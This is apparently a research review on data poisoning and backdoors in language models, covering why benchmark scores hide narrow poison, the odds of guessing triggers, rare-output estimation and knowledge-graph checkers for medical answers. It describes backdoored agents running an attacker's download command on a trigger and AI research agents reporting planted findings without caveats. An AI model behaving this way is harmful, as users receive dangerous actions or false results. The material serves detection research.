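| Subject of the advice | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines | 81.9%, 78.9% | 73.6%, 69.9% | 64.3%, 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8%, 80.2% | 73.1%, 71.7% | 67.7%, 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2%, 81.5% | 72.4%, 72.7% | 61.6%, 64.3% |

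Yang and colleagues conclude that the poison had little or no effect on medical ability, which is mostly fair. The largest drop in the table, 6.5 points on PubMedQA, is probably not meaningful, because the three clean models differ from each other by up to 6.1 points on that exam. The vaccine model's loss of 3.7 points on MedMCQA is harder to dismiss, because the clean models are within 1.2 points of each other there and the loss is nearly four times its standard error (a measure of how much such a difference would vary by chance). So fine-tuning only on bad vaccine advice probably reduced this model's medical knowledge somewhat. An outsider who saw only its score of 69.9% would have had no reason to suspect the loss.

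### The right comparison

More recent experiments with continued pretraining, which developers use to update a finished model with new text, show how much the results depend on the comparison model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used it to train models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, and trained a twin of each model on true statements in the same places. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, on average.

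In a separate run, the researchers taught one 9-billion-parameter model a false capital and tested it on all 14,042 MMLU questions. It scored 4.39 points lower than before the training, but only 0.31 points lower than its twin trained on true statements, a difference well within chance. In a similar run with a false claim about the spleen, the model scored 8.0 points below the original and 0.2 points below its twin. Nearly all of the decline came from the extra training, whether the statements were true or false, so a tester who treated a falling score as a sign of poison would have flagged the truthful models too.

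In *Layer of Truth*, a partial counterexample, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 items of general knowledge, varying the share of false versions. With 90% or 100% false text, the models gave the planted answer more than 55% of the time. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, mostly did not change significantly, but HellaSwag scores fell sharply. Training on the true versions lowered HellaSwag scores by 0.15. The researchers call this drop modest, but it would be 15 percentage points if the scores are accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1.

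These models trained only on variations of the same few facts, and after about 1,000 steps their explanations of the false answers began to break down into loops and fragments. In the pretraining experiments, ordinary text surrounded the poison and kept the rest of the model's abilities in use. A falsehood that makes up 0.001% of the data does not cause a general decline that HellaSwag could detect.

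### What on-topic questions would have shown

In all of these experiments, questions about the affected subject revealed a change that showed up only slightly or not at all in the general scores. A tester who saw that change might still not have recognized it as poisoning.

Plain factual errors would be the easiest to detect. Anyone who asks one of Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest can look up the correct answer. A planted product bias is harder to detect because testers can't look up which company makes better printers, and clean models have preferences too. A tester could spot this bias only by comparing the model with a clean one, as the researchers did.

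Medical advice falls somewhere in between. The poisoned GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for the clean version. But Yang and colleagues found that the original Llama-2 70B, which no one had tampered with, recommended it for only 8.0%. Some of its reasons for not recommending it were medically plausible, such as a weakened immune system. A tester who had only the poisoned GPT-4o could have mistaken its caution for an ordinary quirk. The dangerous drug combination would have been a much clearer sign of poisoning, because none of the original models suggested it for more than 3% of patients.

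Testers also need many answers to detect a small dose of poison. The 0.001% vaccine poison raised harmful content by only 4.8%, so a tester who read 20 passages about vaccines would probably have noticed nothing. Even a careful comparison with a clean model would have taken hundreds of passages.

A model can also answer a direct question correctly and still be affected. Tian and Rizoiu built a card game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers about whether the capital is in a given group of four. A small model taught 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000 still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the clean twin's answers led to the true city and the poisoned model's answers led to the planted one. Weakening the model's preference for the true capital, without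 reversing it, was enough to change some decisions.

Their other test used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained further on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so a tester searching for that number would have missed the other 8, some of which reported 13 or 133 arrests.

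## Why does the average score not move?

A benchmark's average falls only if the model gets more of the benchmark's own questions wrong, and a narrow poison changes few of those answers or none. If the poison leaves every other answer alone,

change in score = share of questions that touch the poison × fall in accuracy on those questions

A triggered backdoor affects none of a benchmark's questions unless one happens to contain the trigger. The score therefore stays the same however badly the model behaves when the trigger does appear, and adding more ordinary questions doesn't help. Topic-bound poison affects some questions, but usually such a tiny share that the change in the score can be hard to distinguish from noise.

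### Ten questions among fourteen thousand

MMLU has 14,042 test questions (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*). Suppose ten of them concern the poisoned topic. If poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on those ten from 80% to 20%, the model gets six more questions wrong, and its score drops by 6 ÷ 14,042, or about 0.04 percentage points.

A score is also uncertain because the questions are only a sample of those the test's writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for *n* independent questions marked right or wrong, where *s* is the score:

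standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

For a model scoring 80% on MMLU, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points, about eight times the effect of the poison. The table repeats the calculation for narrower tests, each with the same ten poisoned questions.

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 80% | Drop caused by the poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.34 points | 0.04 points |
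| MedQA | 1,273 | 1.12 points | 0.47 points |
| MMLU, professional medicine only | 272 | 2.43 points | 2.21 points |
| The ten questions alone | 10 | 12.6 points | 60 points |

Adding unrelated questions makes the poison harder to see, because the drop in the average score shrinks as 1/*n* and the standard error only as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Even a medical exam hides the drop. Testing the model on the ten relevant questions alone would expose it, but a tester would need to know the topic to pick them out. Many targets would also have fewer than ten relevant questions. MMLU is unlikely to have even one about which brand of printer is better.

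### Comparing two models question by question

The standard error above overstates the problem for a tester who also has a clean model. Both models can answer the same questions, so the effect of which questions happen to be on the test largely cancels out. Miller recommends this paired comparison, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled experiments testers can use it to detect differences several times smaller. If the two models differed on only six questions, and the poisoned model got all six wrong, the tester could identify the topic by reading those questions, without any statistics.

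But separately trained clean models also disagree with each other. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size used the same text but different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was mostly stable from seed to seed, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (zero means chance-level agreement and one means perfect agreement). If models pick each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same one on about 62% of questions.

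Better models agree with each other more often. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports agreement above 90% on most standard tasks between copies of BERT, an older language model, pretrained with different seeds. Even if we optimistically assume that two clean models differ on only 5% of MMLU questions in whether they answer correctly, that is still about 700 questions. If each is equally likely to favour either model, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √700, or about 26 questions. The six questions lost to the poison would be too few to distinguish from that variation. On MedQA, 5% is 64 questions, with a standard deviation of eight.

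To measure how much the seed changes the score, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. The standard deviation of the final MMLU score was 0.49 points, though these models scored about 26%, barely above guessing. When the models chose between written-out answers without seeing lettered options, they scored 37.5% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The standard deviation on HellaSwag was also 0.12 points. Seed noise can therefore be well below the standard error in the table, but 0.12 points is still almost three times the 0.04 points by which the poison lowers the score. The 0.12 figure may be an underestimate, since all ten models saw the data in the same order.

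The same problem affects safety tests. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretrained models with 1 billion parameters, three from each of 25 datasets, and gave each the same safety training twice. They sent the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated those rates between models:

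| What the two models share | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the dataset nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Rerunning pretraining caused most of the disagreement, and changing the data as well added little, though the dataset mattered more for how often a model failed overall. So an auditor who sees two models fail on different prompts learns very little about whether their data differed. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new models agreed with the original barely more than models with a different seed did. A developer who removed the poison and repeated the run would probably get a model that also differed in ways unrelated to the poison.

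These figures come from small models and may exaggerate the disagreement between large ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones do not. They also found that models converge less reliably on rare words and words with specific content, which a planted claim about an obscure drug would use, than on common words.

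### Why the other answers stay put

The formula assumes that the poison leaves unrelated answers alone. Training tends to produce this result because it minimizes an average over all the text. If ε is the poisoning rate,

training loss = (1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on planted text

When 0.1% of the training text is poisoned, clean text carries 99.9% of the weight, so any change that makes ordinary predictions worse is heavily penalized in training. A trigger lets the model reduce its loss on both clean and poisoned text by keeping its ordinary predictions for ordinary text and responding differently when the trigger is present. Poison tied to a topic conflicts with true statements about that topic, but the rest of the clean text still preserves the model's other abilities.

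Clean data can even help to build the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning, not pretraining, and much higher poisoning rates than web-scale attacks involve. They told a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a certain first name. The lists contained no German, and the original model never answered in German after fine-tuning on them alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts without that name, the resulting model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name and 0% of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

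Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. A simplified version has two inputs, one for the task (continuing a list) and one for the trigger (the name):

strength of the planted behaviour = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so training on these examples alone requires only that *a* + *b* = 1, where *a* is the task's contribution to the behaviour and *b* is the trigger's. According to the researchers, regularization, the tendency of training to prefer simple solutions, then puts most of the weight on the task. A question that mentions the trigger name but doesn't involve number lists therefore produces little of the behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which forces *a* towards 0 and therefore *b* towards 1. The model then shows the behaviour only when the trigger is present. Pretraining differs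 in many ways, but it supplies vast amounts of text without the trigger.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the same pattern exactly for a much simpler system, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the points in one class and flips their labels. For small π, the loss of accuracy on clean points is approximately proportional to π², because the poison moves the neuron's margins for the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, which cancels the term proportional to π. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore cuts the loss of accuracy to about a ten-thousandth. If the neuron can learn to detect the trigger, the trigger's required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction in poison requires a trigger about three times as strong.

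The damage that Halder and colleagues measured in language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters does not follow as simple a law as the neuron's. Their planted documents were chats with a fixed trigger followed by gibberish or French, but they measured only the general damage. To explain the non-integer exponent of this damage, they solved a regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information.

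The result depends on how much clean data the model has for each thing it must learn. If there is plenty, the clean examples dilute the poison everywhere, and the damage is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate when the limit on the influence of extreme examples is fixed. If there are only a few clean examples of each thing, one planted example can overwhelm them. A small share of what the model has learned then becomes badly wrong while the rest is unaffected, and the total damage is that share times the error, the same form as the benchmark formula. This case is more worrying for rare subjects, because the average loss can stay low while the model is very wrong about one of them. Halder and colleagues say that low poisoning rates in language models need further experiments, so the size of the effect at the rates used for backdoors remains uncertain.

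### What a perfect test record proves

A tester could give up on averages and look for a single instance of the bad behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears with probability *p* on each test, independently. The probability of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

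because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero failures in 300 tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Zero in 10,000 show that it is below 0.03%. For an agent that handles a million requests a day, even that would allow up to 300 failures daily.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Hu and colleagues' agents never issued the attacker's command on the 300 ordinary requests in their benchmark, but they issued it in 50.9% of single tries when the file path contained the company's name. If one real request in a million contained such a path, testers would need to draw about 5.9 million requests at random for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, and if their requests never contained the path, no number would be enough.

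Post-training can also remove the few accidental failures that a large test might catch. Immediately after pretraining, three groups of the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned with imitation chats issued the command in response to up to 0.02% of ordinary requests, or one or two answers in thousands. After post-training, none of these models issued it on ordinary requests.

### Guessing the trigger

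A tester might try random strings instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up. Halder and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^*k* possible triggers of *k* tokens. The times below assume one million tests per second, far faster than anyone could test a large model.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 50,257 | Less than a second |
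| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.4 × 10^18 | 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.2 × 10^23 | 10 billion years |

On average, the search would succeed halfway through, which makes little difference. Assuming one test per string is also optimistic, because Hu and colleagues' rare string worked in only 1.8% of single tries on average in their largest agents. Even the right string would usually appear harmless the first time. Knowing what kind of trigger to expect helps far more than testing faster. At the same rate, a tester who suspected company names in file paths could try a million names in a second, but that requires a good guess about the attack.

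### Estimating what no test has shown

Researchers have developed ways to estimate the frequency of behaviours too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely the model is to give a specified bad answer to each test query, not just whether it did. Many queries that never produced the answer in testing have a small probability of producing it. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that in this range the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set.

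In one set of misuse tests, forecasts of the risk across 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method made useful forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test. But it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. A backdoor severely violates this assumption. If the test queries lack the trigger, their probabilities of producing the bad answer can all be close to zero, and a line through the ten highest can't predict a sudden jump to 50.9%. The tester must also specify the bad answer in advance, which someone looking for an unknown backdoor may not be able to do.

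In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in very small models, with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, such as random strings of English words. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be informative.

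The most accurate approach in these experiments was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution that makes the rare output more likely. To correct for the change, it counts each success as *P* ÷ *Q*, where *P* and *Q* are the input's probabilities under the original and new distributions. The method still has to find inputs that produce the output. For a backdoor, that means searching for the trigger, as a tester guessing triggers would, though information from inside the model can guide the search. Under uniformly random tokens, a particular five-token trigger in a fixed position has a probability of about 3 × 10^−24, more than 14 orders of magnitude below the rarest event in these experiments.

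*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each the chance that an input reaches the next level of a score given that it has reached the previous one. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each would reach a one-in-a-billion event. This should work well if getting part of the trigger right raises the score, but there are no intermediate levels if the score changes only when the whole trigger is present.

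Wu and Hilton's second approach, activation extrapolation, needs only ordinary inputs, not one that triggers the rare output. It fits a distribution to the model's final activations on those inputs and estimates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial samples. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. In principle, it could detect a planted response whose trigger nobody has sampled, if ordinary activations contain some trace of that response. If the response uses a part of the network that stays inactive without the trigger, there may be nothing to extrapolate from. Wu and Hilton tested the method on single-token outputs of small models without planted backdoors.

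## Can checking answers against a knowledge graph catch the poison?

Checking answers against a knowledge graph can catch most harmful medical passages, but the version researchers tested against poisoned models also flags more than half of the harmless ones. Alber and colleagues built this checker after prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning had not measurably helped their models. It compares the medical statements in a model's output with a database of accepted facts. It doesn't need access to the weights, a matched clean model or knowledge of what the attacker planted. It can also check every answer given to real users, so it doesn't depend on testers asking the right questions beforehand.

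### From a sentence to a verdict

The knowledge graph is BIOS (Biomedical Informatics Ontology System), which an algorithm compiled from papers and abstracts in PubMed. Each fact is a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "may treat", "may cause" or "contraindication". The full graph has millions of concepts and triplets. Alber and colleagues dropped the synonyms, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

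Suppose a model writes "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". This is true, since a hemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in the brain and aspirin makes blood less likely to clot. The checker handles the sentence in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and rewrites its medical statements as triplets, leaving out vague terms such as "a medication". Here it produces aspirin / does not treat / hemorrhagic stroke.
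2. An embedding model, a small language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, converts each part of the triplet. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the checker can find the nearest concepts and relations in the graph. If the graph has no entry for "lung cancer", for example, this step leads to "lung carcinoma". In the aspirin sentence, both concepts have an obvious match, and the relation nearest to "does not treat" is "may treat".
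3. If the graph contains an exact match for a concept or relation, within a small tolerance, the checker discards the looser matches.
4. The checker looks up the resulting triplet, aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke. The graph doesn't contain it, so the provisional verdict is "false".
5. A language-processing tool looks for a negation in the original relation. It finds one, so the checker reverses the verdict to "true", which is correct.

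Without the last step, the checker would have flagged a true statement. The graph contains almost no negative statements, and Alber and colleagues noticed early on that the embedding models tended to match negative relations to their positive counterparts.

The reversal also creates a weakness, because any denial passes if the graph lacks the fact it denies. Suppose the graph has no link between a vaccine and the disease it prevents. The checker would flag the true claim that the vaccine prevents the disease and accept the false claim that it doesn't. Denials like this are an obvious form of vaccine misinformation.

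The checker then has to combine its verdicts on individual triplets into one for the whole passage. The simplest rule is to flag a passage if any of its triplets fails, and the results are roughly what this rule would produce. The checker caught 81.3% of harmful triplets but 91.9% of harmful passages, probably because a harmful passage often contains several bad statements and the checker needs to catch only one.

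### What the 91.9% leaves out

The abstract of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives two figures for the checker: it captures 91.9% of harmful content, and its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 85.7%. The supplement adds a precision of 80.3% and an accuracy (the share of all passages judged correctly) of 78.1%. None of these is the false-alarm rate, but together they determine it. Let *h* be the share of test passages that were harmful. As shares of all passages,

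harmful and missed = (1 − 0.919) × *h* = 0.081 × *h*

harmless but flagged = 0.919 × *h* × (1 ÷ 0.803 − 1) = 0.225 × *h*

These are the only two kinds of error, and an accuracy of 78.1% means that they add up to 21.9%:

0.081 × *h* + 0.225 × *h* = 0.219, which gives *h* ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were harmful and about 29% were harmless. The checker flagged about 56% of the harmless passages, or about 16% of all passages. Alber and colleagues do not report the 56% figure, which is calculated from their rounded results and could be off by about a percentage point either way.

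A test set with this many harmful passages makes precision look good, because most flags would be right even if the checker flagged at random. Flagging every passage would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 score of about 83%, only about two points below the checker's.

In practice, far fewer passages would be harmful. The table shows what the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce for 1,000 passages with different numbers of harmful ones.

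| Harmful passages in 1,000 | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 715 (the test mix) | 657 | 161 | 80% |
| 200 | 184 | 452 | 29% |
| 50 | 46 | 536 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 559 | 2% |

If 5% of passages were harmful, a reviewer would have to read 582 flagged passages to find 46 harmful ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same 5% prevalence, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 5% rather than 56%.

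The real false-alarm rate might be lower than this suggests, because Alber and colleagues' reviewers looked for content that could harm a patient, while the checker flags statements that the graph doesn't support. A passage with a false but harmless statement would count as a false alarm even though the checker had found a real error. The rate could also differ for stronger models, which write more accurate text than models with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters.

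### What each part contributes

Alber and colleagues replaced parts of the checker one at a time. In the table below, the last column is derived the same way as the 56%, and the last row is calculated for comparison.

| Graph and embedding model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless passages flagged (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIOS with MedCPT (the main version) | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 56% |
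| BIOS with BioClinicalBERT | 92.8% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 80% |
| BIOS with BERT-base | 92.8% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 83% |
| UMLS instead of BIOS | 94.5% | 72.1% | 81.8% | 92% |
| Flagging every passage | 100% | 71% | 83% | 100% |

The three embedding models are about the same size but were trained on different text. MedCPT was trained on records of which articles people clicked on after searching PubMed, BioClinicalBERT on hospital notes, and BERT-base on general English. Replacing MedCPT with either of the others raises recall slightly, but only because the checker flags more text overall, harmful or not.

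The same happens with the graph, but more severely. UMLS (Unified Medical Language System), a resource of the US National Institutes of Health, links equivalent terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. It records synonyms very well but has few other relations. Alber and colleagues point out that it contains no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it, and estimate that it captures only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships. The checker therefore flags nearly every passage. It has the best recall in the experiment but a lower F1 score than flagging everything would.

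In one test on single triplets, the researchers drew 100,000 triplets from the graph itself and scrambled some of them into false ones. Precision was 100% and recall 98.8%, so the lookup works almost perfectly when the graph contains every true statement. On triplets extracted from real passages, the checker flagged about 48% of the harmless ones when GPT-4 did the extraction and about 32% when it was done manually (both figures are derived from published results). Better extraction would therefore reduce false alarms, but a large part of them seem to come from true facts that the graph lacks.

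The smaller steps also involve trade-offs. Handling negation reduced the derived false-alarm rate for triplets from about 44% to 37% and hardly changed recall. Preferring exact matches then raised recall from 74.0% to 81.2%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 48%. Both increases make sense, because a checker with fewer loose matches to choose from will find no match for more statements, whether true or false. Alber and colleagues also tried hand-written rules about incompatible relations, for example that a drug can't both treat a condition and be contraindicated in it. The rules improved F1 by 0.1 points, but they left them out because writing them would be impractical for a graph with many relations.

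### When the graph has no entry

Later checkers try harder to distinguish a false statement from one that the graph simply doesn't cover. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, went back to UMLS, in a 2025 version with 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts. Their checker, FAITH, doesn't require a direct link between two concepts. It finds the shortest path between them, which may pass through other concepts, and calculates roughly

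score = similarity between the claimed relation and the relations on the path ÷ penalty for long paths and generic concepts

FAITH penalizes paths through very general concepts more heavily because almost anything connects to them. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative scores suggest a contradiction. If UMLS has no entry for one of the concepts, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score.

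Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 exam questions from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official answer key. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.696, much higher than the correlations for other automatic methods. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, which FAITH identified with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. In 83.6% of these answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. FAITH would be useful for directing a reviewer's attention, but it is far from reliable enough to block answers automatically.

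Leaving out unverifiable claims reduces false alarms but can let poisoned claims go unchecked. If an attacker invents a side effect or makes claims about a drug too new for the graph, FAITH won't score those claims. Alber and colleagues' checker would flag them, along with many true statements about the same drug. Zhou and colleagues did not test poisoned models, so how often FAITH would miss poison this way is unknown.

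A third approach uses the graph only as a second check. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into single claims and uses small language models to judge whether passages retrieved from PubMed support them. It then scores each claim separately against a knowledge graph. One example claim was that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, so the text check gave the claim a 93% probability of being supported. Its graph score was 5% and its combined score was 18%, so the checker correctly rejected it.

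Ji and colleagues compared two knowledge graphs. DRKG, built for finding new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the concept pairs in the claims being checked, while BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. With text alone, the checker marked 29.2% of claims as contradicted. Adding DRKG raised this to 34.2%, and adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to coverage, arguing that an incomplete graph creates false contradictions.

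That is plausible, but the two graphs were also used with different methods for matching concepts and scoring claims, so the comparison isn't clean. DRKG's effect also varied a lot across the three medical models tested. It nearly doubled the contradiction rate for one, from 14.6% to 27.3%, and halved it for another, from 20.7% to 10.4%.

To limit the damage from gaps in the graph, Ji and colleagues used BioPortal's score only when the text check rated a claim as supported with high confidence and the graph strongly contradicted that rating. These conditions held for 12.3% of the claims they could link to the graph. The graph helped most on the subjects it was built for. Its changes to verdicts were right 72% of the time for drug side effects and 68% for treatments, but 23% of its changes on lifestyle claims made the verdict worse.

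Coverage also depends on the kind of fact. *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT for facts about diseases and looked for each one in the literature. They found 89% to 91% of the links ChatGPT gave between diseases and drugs or genes, but only 49% to 62% of the links it gave between diseases and symptoms. A checker that flagged everything it couldn't find would therefore be least reliable on symptoms, which many patients ask about.

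### Beyond medicine

Medicine has unusually good knowledge graphs. For most other fields, the nearest equivalent is Wikidata, a general graph that volunteers maintain, and language models can produce claims about many things that aren't in it. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes 100 million triplets that researchers extracted from GPT-4.1 by prompting it for facts about one person, then about everything mentioned in the answers. Only 43% of the triplets' subjects were in Wikidata. When the researchers checked 100 random triplets by hand, 75% were correct and 14% were wrong.

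The successor to that collection merges different names for the same thing, and a smaller share of its entries is missing from Wikidata. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that 36.8% of 1,000 sampled entries were absent. Most of the missing entries were obscure, and 89% occurred fewer than five times in the collection.

*LLMpedia* (2026) provides the most useful figures for estimating false alarms, though it used Wikipedia instead of a graph. It checked a random sample of 1,000 articles from about a million that GPT-5-mini wrote for an encyclopedia. Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the sampled subjects. Of the claims about those covered subjects, 68.4% were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. A checker that flagged every claim it couldn't confirm would therefore flag 31.7% of them, and only about one in 26 flagged claims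 would be known to be false. Some of the unverifiable claims may also be false, but the flags would be useful only if a high proportion were.

The unverifiable share rose from 4% for subjects close to the starting point to 43% for the most distant ones. This is a problem for detecting poison because obscure subjects also have few true documents to compete with planted ones. These three collections overstate the problem for everyday use, though, since researchers pushed the models to list everything they knew, while users mostly ask about better-known subjects.

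### When the graph itself is wrong

The graph can contain errors as well as omissions, in which case the checker will accept some false statements and flag the true ones that contradict them. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) compares another medical graph, PrimeKG, with the drugs doctors prescribed during 183,950 hospital admissions. The treatments PrimeKG lists look sound, since patients with a condition had about three times the odds of receiving a drug listed as a treatment for it. But doctors as a group did not avoid the drugs it lists as contraindicated.

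The researchers then kept only the patterns that held in two separate halves of the patients. These prescribing patterns supported 649 of the listed contraindications and contradicted 1,817 relations. Not all 1,817 are necessarily errors, since doctors sometimes give a risky drug because the alternatives are worse. But PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, although it is a standard treatment for that reaction, so a checker built on PrimeKG would flag an answer that correctly recommended it.

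Attackers could also plant errors in the graph. BIOS draws on the medical literature, so a false claim in a paper that reaches PubMed could end up as a triplet. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), tested this on a graph they built from 3.8 million papers, covering 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. For each pair of a drug and a disease, they added one fake abstract written by a language model, then used software that reads the graph to rank drugs by their relevance to the disease. In 71.3% of the pairs, the chosen drug rose from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

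This experiment concerned rankings, whereas Alber and colleagues' checker tests only whether a triplet is in the graph. An attacker can probably pass that test more easily, because a single planted link is enough, however weak the rest of the evidence. Rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable. The attack had less effect on larger and more varied graphs, and less on a graph built from peer-reviewed papers than on one built from preprints. A strict filter for suspicious links also reduced the effect, but a filter based on GPT-4 let through 78.2% of the fake abstracts.

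Graphs that a language model builds from a small set of documents can be even more fragile. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing 60 of 134,072 words cut the accuracy of a question-answering system that relied on such a graph from 95% to 50%.

Honest scientists who use AI agents could also introduce false findings into the literature. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave three commercial AI agents research questions on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and put altered datasets where the agents would find them. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent reported the planted finding without noticing the manipulation or adding a caveat. None of the subjects was medical, but if an agent made the same mistake with a medical dataset and a scientist published the result, a knowledge graph compiled from the literature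 could include the false finding.

A graph compiled before the attack would avoid this problem if the auditor knew roughly when the attack began. But it would lack facts about newer drugs, so the checker would either raise more false alarms about them or skip them, as FAITH does.

### Behaviour that contains no triplet

Much of the poison in the earlier experiments would produce no false statements for a graph to catch. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned issue a command that downloads the attacker's script, and a command isn't a factual claim. A preference for one printer brand is an opinion. Gibberish may contain no statements at all, and a model that switches to German may say only true things.

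Omissions are just as hard to detect. When the poisoned GPT-4o in Yang, Jin and colleagues' experiment failed to recommend a vaccine, the missing advice left no triplet to extract. The check might catch a false reason for the omission, but it would miss an omission with no explanation.

Tian and Rizoiu show that checking stated facts can miss harm even when the poison is a plain factual error. In their card game about capital cities, training on false capitals made all eight models choose correctly less often. Gemma-2-9B's rate of correct choices fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but its choices of the planted capital rose by only 10.3 points. Most of its extra errors were other cities, because the game's fixed rules can lead to a third city when some of a model's answers point to the true capital and others to the false one. Further training on true statements corrected the models' direct answers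 but not the decisions built on them, so a fact-checker would have passed a model that was still choosing badly.

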